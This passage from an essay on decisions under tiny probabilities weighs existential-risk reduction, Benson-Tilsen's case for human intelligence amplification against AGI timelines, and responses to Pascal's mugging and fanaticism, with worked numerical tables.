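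However, "catastrophe" covers very different losses. Cappelen and colleagues include extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. Many people would care a great deal which of these happened. To them, a plan that slightly lowers the chance of winning could be better if it makes defeat much less terrible.

William MacAskill and colleagues at Forethought, a research group, have argued since 2025 that even futures that avoid catastrophe could differ enormously in value. For example, people might survive under bad institutions, or with mistaken values that become permanent. Suppose the future's expected value is the chance that humanity survives multiplied by the share of its potential that it would then achieve. With an 80% chance of survival and a 10% share, the expected value is 8% of what was possible.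 Raising the chance of survival to 100% would increase this to 10%, while raising the share to 100% would increase it to 80%.

Humanity's position on the success curve also matters here. At those figures, adding one percentage point to the share achieved is worth eight times as much as adding one to the chance of survival. If the chance of survival were 0.1%, adding a point to it would be worth 100 times as much as adding one to the share. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's estimate, unlike an optimist about survival, can therefore come close to following Bostrom's rule without agreeing that all surviving futures are equally good.

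A future that achieves 40% of its potential falls short of one that achieves 80%, however each is classified. A defender of the rule could say that a future which permanently wastes most of its potential is itself an existential catastrophe. That fits Bostrom's broad definition, but it only changes which futures count as catastrophes.

Some outcomes may also give humanity only part of what is at stake. In a simple model, Cappelen and colleagues compare a single superintelligent AI, which either is aligned or destroys humanity, with a large population of AIs that bargain. If each AI has a 30% chance of being aligned, the single AI gives humanity a 30% chance of getting all the resources, while bargaining gives it about 30% of them for certain. Most people would prefer the certain share, but an all-or-nothing payoff leaves out that possibility. The model fails if the AIs fight instead of bargaining,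 or if a few misaligned ones can kill everyone.

Vredenburgh raises the possibility that humanity survives for a very long time at an unacceptably low level of welfare. Cappelen and colleagues think this is unlikely, since an AI that competed with people for resources would have little reason to leave them even enough to live on. But they accept that their definition leaves this outcome out. Anyone who counts it as a loss has to subtract its probability from every estimate of success.

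### Whether surviving once is enough

Winning a card game ends it, but humanity could survive AI and then face another danger. The philosopher David Thorstad has shown how much the value of surviving the present danger depends on the risk of later ones.

Suppose humanity faces the same risk *r* of extinction every century, and each century it survives is worth *v*. If it gets through this century, it can expect to survive 1/*r* centuries in all, counting this one, so getting through is worth *v*/*r*. Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*. The chance of survival rises by *f* × *r*, and

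value of the reduction = (*f* × *r*) × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*

Removing all of this century's danger is worth one century, however high or low the risk is. At a risk of 20% a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth only a tenth of a century. Higher risk makes each reduction larger in percentage points but also leaves less of a future to save, and these two effects cancel out.

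That is still a lot by ordinary standards. For a population of eight billion, cutting the risk of extinction by two percentage points means 160 million fewer expected deaths. Thorstad is arguing against the much stronger claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value because of the immense future it protects. The same reduction is worth more if life improves. If the second century is worth 2*v*, the third 3*v* and so on, it is worth half a century at today's value, which is five times as much as before but still nowhere near astronomical.

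The main reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils", with high risk now and very low risk later. Suppose the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period and 0.01% afterwards.

| Length of the dangerous period, including this century | Value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, in centuries |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 200 |
| 10 centuries | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.10 |
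| It never ends | 0.10 |

So the danger has to end soon, and the later risk has to be very low. If it fell to 1% after this century, the reduction would be worth only two centuries.

Several arguments support the reply. A richer society can spend more on safety, and people spread over many worlds would be harder to wipe out. Dangers to individuals also often pass. For example, someone who recovers from a serious infection usually returns to something like their earlier risk of dying. But new technology could raise the risk to humanity and keep it high, and humanity's long survival before that technology wouldn't disprove this.

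Which picture is right could depend on AI. If humanity survives by building reliably aligned AI, that AI might help prevent later catastrophes and so end the dangerous period. A 50-year ban, or oversight that worked only until the next advance, would leave the danger in place but could still give people time to find a lasting solution.

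## A worked case: slow remedies and short AI timelines

Human intelligence amplification means making people, living or not yet born, much more intelligent than they would otherwise be. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ*, which gave the general rule about outs, argues that amplification is one of humanity's few outs against AGI, and that people should work on it even if AGI will probably arrive first. He gives numbers, so readers can check most of the steps in his argument.

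### The proposal

Benson-Tilsen favours reprogenetics, technology that lets parents make genetic choices for a future child. Researchers compare the DNA and test results of many people to build polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants. Some companies already use these scores to help parents choose between embryos, but the effect on intelligence is small. Larger effects would need new methods, such as growing eggs and sperm from stem cells and selecting whole chromosomes.

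He wants to give parents the option of having a child with an expected IQ of about 175, which is five standard deviations above average and roughly the level of a one-in-a-million genius. He says the evidence is close to certain only for changes of up to about 0.8 standard deviations, or 12 IQ points, in people fairly near the average.

The main objection to reprogenetics is that children take a long time to grow up. Benson-Tilsen accepts that it is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. Amplifying adults would be quicker if anyone knew how, and he says he would probably join a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to do it. Without such a project, he expects it to take decades too. Billions of living people provide natural evidence about genes, but nobody has comparable evidence about brain implants or drugs, and each experiment could take months or years.

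### Why he calls it an out

Benson-Tilsen thinks outs are scarce because alignment is so hard. In *New cause area* (2026), an appeal to effective altruists, he says he spent about a decade on the problem, much of it at MIRI, and concluded that more money and people would hardly help now. He thinks progress depends on rare insight, which amplification could make more common.

He considers a pause in AGI development a top priority, but he asks what people would do with the extra time. Governments could detect and stop large training runs, which need enormous data centres. They would find it much harder to stop theoretical research on ordinary computers, so the ideas needed for AGI would keep accumulating. He compares a pause without a long-term remedy to bailing out a boat without patching the hull. Amplified people might provide that remedy by solving alignment, by working out how to enforce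 a stronger ban, or by delivering the medical and material progress that people hope to get from AGI.

However, his view of alignment also weakens his case. A harder problem leaves fewer other outs, but it also makes amplified people less likely to solve it. He is unsure whether they would help more by solving alignment or by finding some other way to make the world safe.

### What ten years are worth

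Suppose AGI has the same chance *h* of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, and that its arrival before the remedy is fatal. Humanity then reaches year *t* with probability (1 − *h*)^*t*. Having the remedy in year 40 instead of year 50 changes the result only if AGI would have arrived between those dates, so

value of ten years = (1 − *h*)^40 − (1 − *h*)^50

Benson-Tilsen works this out for yearly chances of 5% and 10%. The same formula gives the other two rows.

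| Yearly chance of AGI | Chance it arrives within 15 years | Chance of reaching year 40 | Chance of reaching year 50 | Value of ten years, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26% | 44.6% | 36.4% | 8.2 |
| 5% | 54% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 79% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 96% | 0.013% | 0.001% | 0.01 |

If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, it will probably arrive within 14 years, but a remedy 40 years away is still worth hurrying. At 20% it isn't, because AGI will almost certainly have arrived by year 40. Hurrying is most valuable when the yearly chance is about 2.2%. Below that, its value falls because AGI often arrives after year 50, when even the slower remedy would be ready.

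His earlier model, in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), treats the remedy's date as uncertain. It assumes that amplified people have no chance of solving alignment in the first 20 years after the method is created. They then go through ten successive stages of research, averaging two years each. Starting this plan in five years instead of ten is worth 2.3 points at 5% a year and 0.4 points at 10%.

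### What one project could add

These figures assume that the remedy is certain to work, that AGI is certain to be fatal without it, and that extra effort gains the full ten years. A real project has to multiply by a factor for each:

gain ≈ value of ten years × chance the remedy works × chance that AGI would otherwise be fatal × share of the ten years gained

The second factor has the same role as the chance that the rest of a plan works. Suppose the remedy has a 20% chance of working, AGI has a 50% chance of being fatal without it, and a project brings the remedy forward by two years. If the chance of AGI arriving is 5% a year, the gain is 5.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10 percentage points. At 10% a year the gain is 0.02 points, and at 20% it is 0.0002 points.

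The last factor is only approximate. AGI is less likely to arrive in year 49 than in year 41, because by year 49 it is more likely to have arrived already, so the first years gained are worth less than the later ones. At 5% a year, the exact figure for moving the remedy from year 50 to year 48 is 0.08 points. For a population of eight billion, that is still more than six million expected deaths avoided.

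Nobody knows how many years a project could gain. Someone replying in the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2* guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong reprogenetics technically possible within five to ten years. After that, the children would still need time to grow up.

### Whether an earlier remedy is as good as a longer pause

Benson-Tilsen claims that if humanity has a single long-term out, bringing it forward by a year is worth exactly as much as making a pause last a year longer. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he had said more cautiously that getting the remedy sooner was "almost as valuable".

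Let *X* be the year the remedy is ready and *T* the year AGI arrives. Humanity survives if *X* < *T*. Delaying AGI by a year changes the condition to *X* < *T* + 1, and finishing the remedy a year sooner changes it to *X* − 1 < *T*, which is the same condition. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, either change raises the chance of surviving until a remedy due in year 50 from 7.7% to 8.1%.

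The two are equal only if the pause stops all progress towards AGI for the full year while work on the remedy continues at its usual speed. If the pause only halves that year's risk, it is worth about half as much. This matters for Benson-Tilsen's argument because he expects a ban to miss much of the theoretical research.

A pause is worth more than an earlier remedy if there are several outs, because it gives all of them another year. It can also be worth more if it removes a dangerous year rather than postponing it. Suppose the risk is 10% a year for ten years and 2% a year afterwards, perhaps because a race between companies has ended. A pause that removes one of the 10% years adds 1.7 percentage points to the chance of reaching year 50. Bringing the remedy forward from year 50 to year 49 avoids only a 2% year and adds 0.3 percentage points.

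Benson-Tilsen calls a pause without progress towards an out "wasted". That is true if only humanity's final survival counts, but people alive during the pause still gain years of life. Bostrom, who has modelled the best time to launch superintelligence, agrees that waiting brings little benefit when safety progress is very slow. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, he finds that this favours launching soon, in a comparison that also counts the lives superintelligence might extend.

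### What forecasters expect

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that it happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each of these by 80% gives roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, or a yearly chance of about 2% to 3%. If the remaining 20 points of the 80% are spread evenly over the rest of the century, having a remedy in 2066 instead of 2076 is worth about six points before scaling down. That is close to Benson-Tilsen's result at 5%.

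The panel, though, was forecasting a weaker form of AGI, one that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI in Benson-Tilsen's stronger sense could arrive years later, so the panel's dates may be too early for his purpose.

Other forecasters expect AGI sooner. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) shows that everyone it tracked who updated between January and April 2026 moved their date closer. In 2023, Benson-Tilsen himself gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years and put the median around 2075, so his 5% and 10% examples are concessions to readers with shorter timelines.

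A single yearly rate also describes an uncertain person's beliefs poorly. In March 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to say precisely when AI will transform the world. *Monday AI Radar 18* gives his 80% range as 3 to 100 years. No constant rate fits that range, since a rate high enough to give a 10% chance within three years leaves only a 3% chance of waiting more than a hundred, instead of 10%.

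This kind of uncertainty strengthens the case for slow remedies. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 20% or 2%. Using the average, 11%, they would value the ten years at 0.7 points. Calculating each case separately and then averaging the results gives 4.1 points, almost all from the 2% case. So a person can think AGI is quite likely within five years and still have good reason to support a remedy for year 40, provided they give substantial weight to a long wait.

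### New proofs and the question of original ideas

Benson-Tilsen doubts short timelines partly because he thinks current AIs get most of their abilities by copying skills that people have already demonstrated. He thinks humans are much better at learning from few examples and forming new concepts. In August 2026, a commenter pointed to models that had discovered new theorems, and Benson-Tilsen replied that he had never expressed much scepticism about theorem proving.

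Much stronger results followed that autumn. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

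These proofs count against the copying explanation, at least in mathematics, because nobody had published a proof to copy. They don't refute everything Benson-Tilsen said. In 2023 he wrote that the abilities that best reveal understanding take a long time, lack a clear score and have few examples to learn from. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is long and had no precedent, but it has a clear score because a computer can check it. Claude also had human help. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. Benson-Tilsen's doubt is now most plausible for work that nobody can check automatically, such as deciding which concepts a new field needs.

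The proofs also affect two inputs to his calculation. If someone raises the yearly chance of AGI from 5% to 10% because of them, the value of the ten years falls by about four fifths. The proofs may also lower the chance that the remedy works, because a child born in 2030 would start research around 2050, alongside the successors of the AIs that solved these problems in 2026. Amplified people would add a great deal only if AIs still couldn't do the necessary thinking or couldn't be trusted to do it.

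### Planning for short or long timelines

Some people accept the arithmetic but think their effort would achieve more if they assumed that AGI was close. Delaney gives two reasons for this in *What timelines to act on*. If AGI comes soon, few people will have a chance to help, so each of them matters more, and the world will still resemble the present one, so they can plan for it better.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a tentative research note, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Longer timelines give people more time to train researchers and build organisations. Forethought also estimates that a future without AI takeover would be worth 30% to 50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 one, largely because a sudden leap in AI could let a few people seize power. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage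 point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

Forethought concludes that work to prevent takeover probably achieves the most if AI automates its own research in two to ten years, with direct work suited to the earlier part of that range and funding to the later part. This counts against reprogenetics, which would come too late even for Forethought's 2045 scenario. But Forethought doesn't consider how likely each scenario is, and it notes that delaying long-term work can have drawbacks.

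Benson-Tilsen replies that very short timelines leave few outs to work on. The moderator who featured his post had shorter timelines but agreed with him, and said a critic would have to dispute this point. Karnofsky would dispute it, because he thought ordinary safety work had a fair chance of succeeding.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that even a correct belief in short timelines leads to a bad division of effort if everyone acts on it separately. Each funder pays for the same few projects at the top of the list, and a project that would take 30 years to produce results gets no funding. He asks whether a person would do more good as the 3,000th working on AI safety or the third working to speed up amplification. The argument is reasonable, but being third is an advantage only if such a small group can make the remedy arrive sooner.

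If timelines are short, amplification could help only by changing what people want before any amplified child grows up. If it offered a credible route to cures and prosperity, fewer people might think AGI worth the risk. Benson-Tilsen expects this effect to be small. A critic of *New cause area* replied that companies build AGI because they think they can and expect it to be cheaper and easier to control than brilliant people. Even a small effect would matter, because lowering the yearly chance from 5% to 4.9% for 50 years would be worth about as much as having the remedy a year earlier.

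### Whether smarter people would speed up AI

The calculation treats the date of AGI as independent of the remedy, but amplified people could bring that date closer if they worked on AI. Benson-Tilsen takes this possibility seriously, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists ways it could happen. Theoretical AI research depends on difficult ideas, so it would gain more from extra brainpower than regulation would, since regulation depends on persuasion and the time politics takes. Alignment research might also gain less than AI research, because it offers fewer experiments to learn from and may depend more on wisdom and patience, which IQ tests don't measure.

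A reader of that post noted that millions of people have very high IQs and almost none of them work on AI risk. This is evidence that intelligence alone doesn't lead people to work on the problem, but it is weaker evidence about how well they would do if they worked on it.

Benson-Tilsen gives the other side in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). He starts with the reversal test, which Bostrom has used for questions about enhancement. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest, so more intelligence would probably help. He admits this isn't a proof, and his later post contains a counterargument, that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change in either direction could weaken them. He also argues that causing a disaster takes less understanding than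 preventing one, so extra understanding should favour prevention.

Amplification would not have to speed up AI research very much to cancel its own benefit. Suppose it would save humanity in year 40, but amplified people would raise the yearly chance of AGI during the 20 years before that. Suppose also that another remedy, without this side effect, would be ready in year 50. If the yearly chance is otherwise 5%, amplification is the worse choice if it raises that chance above 7.4%.

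The comparison changes if amplification is the only remedy and will arrive anyway. Speeding it up by ten years then brings forward both the dangerous period and the rescue. With a yearly chance of 7.4% during those 20 years, the ten years are still worth 3.1 points, down from 5.2.

### Ethical objections

Many of the strongest objections are unrelated to timing. Commenters on both the *FAQ* and *New cause area* pointed to the history of eugenics, in which governments and experts decided who should have children. One argued that Benson-Tilsen's good intentions offer little protection, because he won't control the technology once it exists. If only one of two neighbouring countries adopted it, its people might come to treat those in the other as inferior.

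Benson-Tilsen replies that eugenics gives an authority the power to define good traits, while he wants parents to choose for their own children, without pressure from the state. He supports cheap access, independent checks on companies' claims and international rules against coercion. He concedes that an authoritarian government might try to breed obedience, but thinks the worst possibilities are unlikely. These safeguards are sensible, but most depend on future governments and companies choosing to adopt them.

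Other objections are that the children can't consent, and that if a combination of genes has harmful effects, it may take decades to find out. Benson-Tilsen answers that parents already make many choices for their children, and that later generations' experience should guide the rules. One commenter preferred amplifying adults because they can decide for themselves.

If the technology harms children or encourages discrimination, it does so whether or not amplified people ever help with AI, while the benefit has to be multiplied by several small numbers. Benson-Tilsen largely avoids weighing these harms against that benefit. He says society should mostly judge reprogenetics without considering AI risk, partly because it is wrong to treat children as instruments. If reprogenetics is good for children and society on those terms, any reduction in AI risk is a bonus. Otherwise, a gain of a tenth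 of a percentage point would have to justify harming people who had no say.

### Which inputs decide the verdict

The inputs differ greatly in how far they can move the result. These ranges are illustrative:

| Input | From | To | Change in the estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of AGI | 20% | 2% | About 700 times |
| Time gained, from year 50 | Three months | Five years | About 23 times |
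| Chance the remedy works | 2% | 40% | 20 times |
| Chance that AGI would otherwise be fatal | 10% | 100% | 10 times |

Nearly all of the first row's effect comes from yearly chances above 5%. Anyone who is confident of 20% a year should reject the proposal as an answer to AI risk, whatever they think of the other inputs. Between 2% and 5%, the value of the ten years changes by less than a factor of two. In that range, arguing further about timelines matters much less than working out whether very large genetic gains are possible, whether the people who had them would reduce the danger, and how many years a new project could save.

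## When the chance of success is too small to pursue

A Magic player choosing between a line that wins 1% of the time and one that wins 0.5% should take the first. This would be true even if both chances were a million times smaller, because the cards have no other use.

Outside a game, time and money have other uses, so the size of the chance matters too, as in the earlier contrast between a 2% and a 0.02% improvement in humanity's chance of survival. Suppose a team could save 1,000 lives for certain by vaccinating people, or spend the same budget on a project that would save a million people if it succeeded. If the money would add two percentage points to the project's chance of success, it would save 20,000 lives on average, and the team should fund the project. If it would add only 0.02 points, it would save 200 on average, and the team should vaccinate, even if the project is the only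 remaining out.

### Conceding a lost game

Some positions have no outs. In *Winning Games You've Lost*, Handy imagines a Magic deck of 15 Mountains, which provide the mana for casting spells, and 45 copies of Lava Spike, which deals three damage to the opponent. The opponent has eight life, and the player will be dead in two turns. Even if every draw is a Lava Spike, the player needs three more draws to win. Handy advises conceding and using the time for the next game, or for something other than Magic.

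She checks by imagining the best possible series of draws and seeing whether it wins. If it doesn't, only a blunder by the opponent can help, and an opponent with a lethal attack available will rarely forget to make it.

A small but real chance can also be worth giving up. Suppose a player in a timed best-of-three match has a 2% chance of saving the first game and a 50% chance of winning each later one. Playing on uses time that a deciding third game may need, and an unfinished match is no better for her than a defeat. If playing on adds more than four percentage points to the risk that a third game goes unfinished, she should concede the first game.

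### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying chances by stakes works well in these examples but gives strange results when the chance is minute and the stakes are enormous. Yudkowsky described the problem in 2007 in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and the stranger's number, with one more arrow, is far larger.

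The threat's wildness doesn't make it correspondingly unlikely under the formal version of Occam's razor that Yudkowsky was considering. In that version, a hypothesis becomes less probable as the shortest computer program that describes it gets longer. A very short program can describe 3↑↑↑↑3, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky had no solution, but he was more confident that he shouldn't pay than that the theory was right.

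In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer. Pascal has 10 livres in his wallet, worth one happy day to him. A mugger who has forgotten his gun first offers to bring back 2,000 times the money tomorrow. Pascal refuses because he doubts that the man has so much. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that he will get them. His expected gain is 100 happy days and the wallet is worth only one, so he hands it over. His earlier defence was that bigger promises are harder to keep, but it fails once he gives a fixed probability to the mugger having powers that would let him keep any promise.

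EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* notes that the mugging, unlike Pascal's wager about God, involves no infinite rewards. The paradoxes of infinity therefore can't explain what has gone wrong.

### A chain of good trades

Pascal could keep his wallet if he gave up maximizing expected value, but a similar problem follows from much weaker assumptions. Suppose someone who can save one life for certain receives a series of offers. Each looks like an excellent trade, because it multiplies the number of lives by ten and cuts the chance of saving them by only a tenth, for example from 50% to 45%.

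| Trades accepted | Chance of saving anyone | Lives saved if it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 10 |
| 10 | 35% | 10 billion |
| 50 | 0.5% | 10^50 |
| 132 | 0.00009% | 10^132 |

After 132 trades, the chance of success is below one in a million. If each gamble is better than the one before, and "better than" carries over from step to step, the last gamble is better than saving one person for certain. More trades can make the chance arbitrarily small. This conclusion is fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any certain modest good.

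In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of life, and a devil who offers to trade it. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

They prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have one of three faults. It can be reckless, their word for fanatical, and rank the final gamble above the first. It can be timid, so that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower chance. Or it can be intransitive, so that every trade is an improvement but the final gamble is no better than the first.

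Acting on intransitive preferences can lose a person money. Someone who thinks every trade is an improvement, but the last ticket is worse than the first, would pay to swap the last for the first. They could then accept all the trades again and repeat the cycle until they ran out of money.

Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity, though it looks like caution, requires rejecting clear improvements. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A clearly better version would save 10,000 in 99% of the winning cases and 999 in the rest. The next version would save 100,000 or 998, and so on. After 1,000 improvements, the unlucky cases save nobody. The chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%, and the number saved has grown to 10^1003. A timid person has to refuse a trade like this one, and so must reject at least one of the improvements that lead to it.

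Recklessness can keep people pursuing a goal however unlikely success becomes. Beckstead and Thomas imagine our distant descendants choosing between building a utopia and continuing to look for a way to create infinite value, which they are almost sure is impossible. If they were reckless, they would probably put nearly everything into the search and continue even as they grew more certain that it was hopeless.

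### The defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the reckless answer. It argues that people's horror at this answer is poor evidence against it, because intuitions about small chances are unreliable. In one experiment it cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million.

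His main argument concerns events that nobody can affect. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, gives a simple version, here with invented numbers. Someone can create one happy life for certain or take a 10% chance of creating 11. A distant planet will have no happy lives in exactly the cases where the gamble would succeed. Otherwise it will have between one and ten, each number with a 9% chance. Counting both places, the totals are:

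| Total happy lives | Chance with the sure option | Chance with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

The gamble only moves one percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best, so it must be better. If a planet beyond anyone's influence can't affect which option is better, the gamble is also better without the planet. The same reasoning applies to a one-in-a-million chance of creating 1,000,001 lives.

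Wilkinson shows that the background events don't have to be linked to the gamble, provided their value is uncertain enough. His example is the ancient Indus Valley, about which historians know little. Someone who rejects fanaticism might have to favour a gamble only because they don't know how life went there, even though they know they would stop favouring it whatever historians discovered. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

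Kosonen replies that the principles behind such arguments can't all be right. For gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, the principle that improving the chances makes a gamble better contradicts the principle that faraway uncertainty is irrelevant. The contradiction doesn't affect the table, which has only 11 possible totals, but it makes the general principles less secure. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism doesn't restore common sense either, because nobody can satisfy all the intuitions against fanaticism.

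### Ignoring very small chances

The simplest way to refuse the mugger is to treat very small chances as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Bradley Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Monton argues that people live only once, and that always maximising expected utility can make someone very likely to end up poor and close to death.

Wilkinson answers that moral decisions are different because many people make them, so their gambles can average out. Suppose 1,000 people can each save one life for certain or take an independent 0.2% chance of saving 1,000. If they all gamble, there is about a 59% chance that they will save more lives than by playing safe, and a 27% chance that they will save the same number. But gambles average out only if enough people take them. If all eight billion people on Earth accepted the mugger's offer, each with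 an independent chance, the probability that he would pay even one of them would be less than one in a million. Wilkinson suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many people making such choices, but that would not improve the odds for those on Earth.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith gives another reason to ignore tiny chances. Nobody can calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so a workable rule must let people treat a chance close enough to zero as zero. Wilkinson objects that the same tolerance must apply to the cut-off. If people may ignore chances below one in a million, they may also ignore those slightly above it, and so on until they may ignore all of them. A defender could answer that a word like "tall" is useful even though its boundary is vague, and that the cut-off can be too. Smith prefers a cut-off that varies with the choice, and such a cut-off doesn't have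 to rule out fanaticism.

Any cut-off makes the cases near it look odd. If the cut-off is one in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance at a large enough prize can be better than any sure thing, but a chance just under one in 100,000 at the same prize counts for nothing.

The result can also depend on how someone divides up the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is far above the cut-off, but those years could go in billions of slightly different ways, each with a chance below it. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) argues that theories which ignore improbable states can't escape this problem. Beckstead and Thomas suggest fixing it by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties. The ten happy years then count however finely someone divides them. Cibinel (2023) argues that this version still leads to either nearly fanatical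 choices or circular preferences, and that letting the cut-off vary doesn't help.

A cut-off can also work badly for a group. If a million donors could each add one in a billion to the chance of preventing a disaster, each might ignore their own contribution. If they all did, they would give up a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of preventing it. The best fix is to apply the cut-off to what the whole group could achieve, but that requires deciding who belongs to the group.

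### Putting a ceiling on value

Another solution is to leave the probabilities alone and limit how much the prize can be worth, using what economists call a bounded utility function. Suppose each additional life saved adds less value than the one before, and the total can never exceed a million times the value of saving the first. A one-in-10-quadrillion chance is then worth at most a ten-billionth of a life, whatever the mugger promises.

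The obvious objection to a ceiling on value is that the last person saved matters as much as the first. Beckstead and Thomas add that a ceiling makes people absurdly cautious even at ordinary odds. Suppose a person must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives either 10 billion years of happy life or an hour of misery. The second gives either 10^80 happy years or an hour and one second of misery. If 10 billion happy years already come close to the ceiling, the extra years add almost nothing, so the person should choose the first toss to avoid a possible extra second of misery.

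A ceiling on the value of the whole world also makes the value of an act depend on distant events. If enough wonderful lives had already existed in other galaxies, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would add almost no value. A defender can apply the ceiling only to the difference that a person's own act makes. Lives in other galaxies then no longer affect the result, but groups may save fewer people. In the example of the 1,000 people, a ceiling of 400 lives would make each gamble worth only 0.8 lives. They would all choose the sure option, though together they would probably save more people by gambling. A ceiling is easier to accept for the value of extra years in one's own life.

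People who are only fairly sure that value has a ceiling will still be reckless if they combine rival theories of value by expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas show that giving any weight to a theory without a ceiling has this effect. This may be a reason to combine the theories in some other way.

### Distrusting enormous estimates

Pascal could also have questioned his own figures. Smith and Winkler proposed correcting for the optimizer's curse by combining an estimate with what is known about similar cases. This correction can make a huge promise worth less than a modest one.

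Suppose the benefits of projects follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. Someone estimates that a new project has a benefit of *X*, but the estimate's typical error is as large as *X* itself. The best combined estimate is

*X* / (1 + *X*²)

| Claimed benefit | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

Above one unit, larger claims count for less because their error grows with them. This is consistent with how people discount advertisements that promise too much.

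The weakness of this correction is its assumption that the value of projects follows a bell curve, which makes it almost impossible for any project to be 1,000 times better than usual. If a few projects really are that good, the correction should be much weaker, and a large claim can deserve attention. Distrusting the estimate also doesn't prevent every mugging, since someone who allows even a slight chance of an unlimited prize can face the original problem again.

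The economist Robin Hanson suggested a stricter correction, a "leverage penalty", which lowers the starting probability that one person controls the fate of a huge number of others. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that it could penalise claims that are probable enough to act on. Under the penalty, an astronomer who could save eight billion people from an asteroid might start with a one-in-eight-billion chance that the danger is real. If an observation then multiplied the odds by a million, the chance would still be only about one in 8,000. A defender can reply that further observations would soon overcome the penalty, while the mugger offers no evidence. That is a good practical difference between the two cases, but it doesn't settle how large the penalty should be.

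### Three quantities in one vote

When people call a chance "tiny", they may mean any of these:

- the chance that the whole effort succeeds
- the difference one person makes to that chance
- a figure with so little evidence behind it that it could be wrong by a factor of a million

In an election, a candidate's chance of winning is different from the chance that one vote decides the result. A candidate in a close national election may have an even chance of winning, while one vote has perhaps a one-in-10-million chance of deciding it. Polls and past elections provide evidence for both figures. If the better result would be worth $100 to each of 100 million people, that vote has an expected value of $1,000 to them in total. In a safe district, a candidate may be 99% likely to win, but one more vote has almost no chance of changing the result.

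| Case | Chance the effort succeeds | Difference one person makes | Basis for the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote in a close election | About 50% | One in 10 million | Polls and past results |
| Vote in a safe district | 99% | Practically none | Polls and past results |
| Jones casting Char at Ruel | At most about 9% | At most about nine points | A count of the cards |
| Pascal paying the mugger | One in 10 quadrillion | One in 10 quadrillion | A guess in an alley |

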